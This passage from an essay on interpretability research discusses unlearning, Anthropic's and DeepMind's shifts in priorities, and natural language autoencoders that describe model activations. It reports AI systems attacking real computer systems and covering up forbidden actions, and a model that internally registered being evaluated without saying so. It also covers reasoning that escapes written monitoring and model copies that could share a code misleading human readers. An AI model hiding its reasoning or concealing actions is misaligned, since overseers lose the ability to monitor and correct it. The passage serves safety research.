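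The description "the model no longer answers these questions" may be adequate for someone who only offers the model through a supervised service, but not for someone who plans to publish the weights, because other people could then try to recover any hidden knowledge. Hendrycks and Hiscott list unlearning among the achievements of representation engineering, but a fall in test scores alone cannot show whether a method removed the knowledge or only hid it.

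### Anthropic's change of priorities

Interpretability teams at two large companies have changed their aims for practical reasons. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards directly solving particular problems that suited its strengths. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

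Lindsey's reasons come from changes in the models. Developers now need interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect a model's behaviour. Reading what a model writes may also become a less reliable safeguard as models do more reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act.

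A description of a model's whole state suits questions like these better than a list of neurons does. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to reconstruct the vector from those words. The reconstruction would fail if the description contained no information about the vector. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this.

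The method rewards accurate reconstruction, and a description can allow accurate reconstruction without being true. Two copies of a model could in principle settle on wording that works as a code between them but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithfulness, and they checked their audit findings with independent methods. A high-level account can therefore suggest where to look, but confirming it may require other evidence, including evidence from smaller units.

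Anthropic has kept part of its older programme. Lindsey lists basic research on model cognition and generalisation (how a model extends what it has learned to new situations) alongside monitoring and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Work on components also continued during the year of the change, with the study of interference weights in August and the two neuron studies in November. The new priorities reflect what the team expects to be useful soon, and do not settle whether anyone could eventually take a language model apart completely.
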